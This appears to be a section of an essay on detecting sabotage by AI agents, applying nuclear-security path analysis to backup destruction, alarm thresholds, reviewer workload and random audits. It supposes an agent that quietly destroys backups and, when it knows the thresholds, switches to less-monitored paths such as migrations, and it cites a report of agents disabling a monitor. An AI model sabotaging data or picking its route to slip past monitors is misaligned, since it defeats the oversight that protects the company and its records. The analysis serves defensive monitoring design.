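Here d₁ to dₖ are the detection probabilities along the path, and k is the critical detection point. The full EASI model also includes the chance that the alarm reaches the guards and allows for uncertainty in how long the intruder and the guards take.

Suppose the agent shortens retention on day 0 and runs the clean-up job on day 10. The last good copy expires on day 17, and a test restoration fails the next day. The monitor detects each of the agent's two actions with probability 0.3, and the failed test has a 0.9 chance of alerting someone. The chance of detecting the sabotage at some point is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 95 percent, but the failed test comes too late to save a good copy.

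If the company needs two days to investigate and restore the records, the clean-up job is the critical detection point, because seven days remain after it. The probability of interruption is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If people read the alarms only once a week, a response can take up to nine days. Then only an alarm about the retention change is sure to leave enough time, and the probability falls to 0.3. Reading alarms sooner would help this company more than improving the test restoration.

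An agent that closes the shared cloud account destroys the records and the backups at once. An alarm raised afterwards would be too late, so the monitor has to hold the request until someone has reviewed it. Fences and locked doors slow intruders at a nuclear plant, but an agent with the right permissions may face no such delays. The company can add delays, for example by keeping deleted records recoverable for thirty days. This gives people more time to respond and so raises s.

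The need to raise an alarm in time also limits how much evidence a monitor can wait for. If an alarm after the last step is too late in the four-step example, the rule that requires one flag catches 66 percent of sabotage in time instead of 76 percent, and the rule that requires two catches 22 percent instead of 35. Jung, Schechter and Berger describe the same problem in detecting worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer. By the time a sequential test has enough evidence, a fast worm may already have targeted thousands of other computers.

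Someone also has to understand what the monitor has noticed. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, 2025 guidance from the UN's nuclear agency, distinguishes sensing an insider's action from assessing it correctly. In its example, an insider throws stolen material over a fence. The guards have a moderate chance of noticing this but a low chance of recognising what it is, so the guidance rates the protection at that step as low. At GitLab, nobody assessed the errors that the backup program detected.

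The IAEA guidance also covers thefts of small amounts over a long period, which are similar to an agent's gradual replacement of correct records with false ones. If the company has a 2 percent chance of detecting each of 100 changes, and the detections are independent, it detects at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A monitor that flags 1 percent of innocent actions will flag at least one action in about 63 percent of innocent jobs with 100 actions.

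### How many alarms can people review?

The cost rule assumes the company can always buy reviewers' time for $100 an alarm. If the company's agents complete 100,000 four-step chains a year, raising an alarm on any flag leads to almost 4,000 reviews. At an hour each, these would keep about two people busy full time. The two-flag rule would require about 60 hours of review a year.

If the company has only one reviewer, reviewing one alarm leaves less time for the others. The reviewer should start with the alarms that have the highest p × h × s × L per minute of review. A moderately suspicious deletion of data whose backups are failing may deserve attention before a very suspicious deletion of data with three good backups.

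People also become less careful when most alarms are false. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate false alarms up to about half the total, but noted that research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested a lower limit. No experiments had then measured the limit for computer security. If reviewers of AI agents respond the same way, a sensitive monitor's false alarms could make it less useful, because s depends on how carefully people read the alarms.

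Suppose every alarm comes in the middle stage, where a careful review of a real case saves $3.2 million on average. Over 100,000 chains that include one sabotage attempt, the one-flag rule saves about $2.4 million and costs $394,000, a net gain of about $2 million. The two-flag rule gains about $1.1 million. But the two-flag rule would be better if the one-flag rule's many false alarms led reviewers to dismiss more than about 38 percent of the real cases it flagged, provided that they reviewed the two-flag rule's far fewer alarms carefully.

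*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which set when a company should act on a signal. For sabotage, the critical detection point limits how long the company can wait.

### When the agent knows the threshold

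A threshold that works well against today's attacks may lead a strategic agent to choose a path with weaker monitoring, as in the attacker–defender models. Suppose the monitor catches a clean-up job or a retention change with probability 0.3, and a migration or a backup failure with probability 0.05. If detection always stops the attack, the agent's best plan is still the clean-up job with shortened retention, which succeeds with probability 0.06 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.029.

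The company now lowers the threshold for clean-up jobs and catches 80 percent of the harmful ones. The same plan would succeed with a probability of only about 0.008, but the agent can switch to the migration with shortened retention, which would succeed with a probability of about 0.020. If the company instead caught 80 percent of harmful retention changes, the agent's best remaining plan would be the clean-up job with backup failures, at about 0.013. The company therefore has to consider the other paths in the tree when it sets the alarm threshold for one step.

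Nuclear security specialists judge a facility by its most vulnerable path, the one with the lowest probability of interruption. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, simulated attacks on an imaginary research institute 100,000 times for each combination of intruder strategy and insider help. The average probability that guards interrupted the intruders was 0.86 when they chose a path at random and 0.83 when they knew the layout and took the weakest path. When an insider also removed detection and delay at one point on the path, these figures fell to 0.79 and 0.73. Knowing the layout made only a small difference at this facility because even its weakest path was well protected. It should make a larger difference at a company that monitors clean-up jobs closely and migrations hardly at all.

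Keeping the threshold secret, like keeping the attack tree secret, may help only for a while. Jung and colleagues note that early scan detectors used simple fixed limits, which attackers could easily avoid once they knew them.

Random reviews are harder to anticipate. If the company thoroughly checks a random 1 percent of all chains, regardless of the monitor's output, every path carries some risk of detection, including paths missing from the tree. This would take about 1,000 reviews a year and would miss most single attempts. But it would also show how often innocent work triggers each flag, which the company needs to know to calculate the likelihood ratios. Random reviews are also useful because monitors can fail or be disabled, as Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*.
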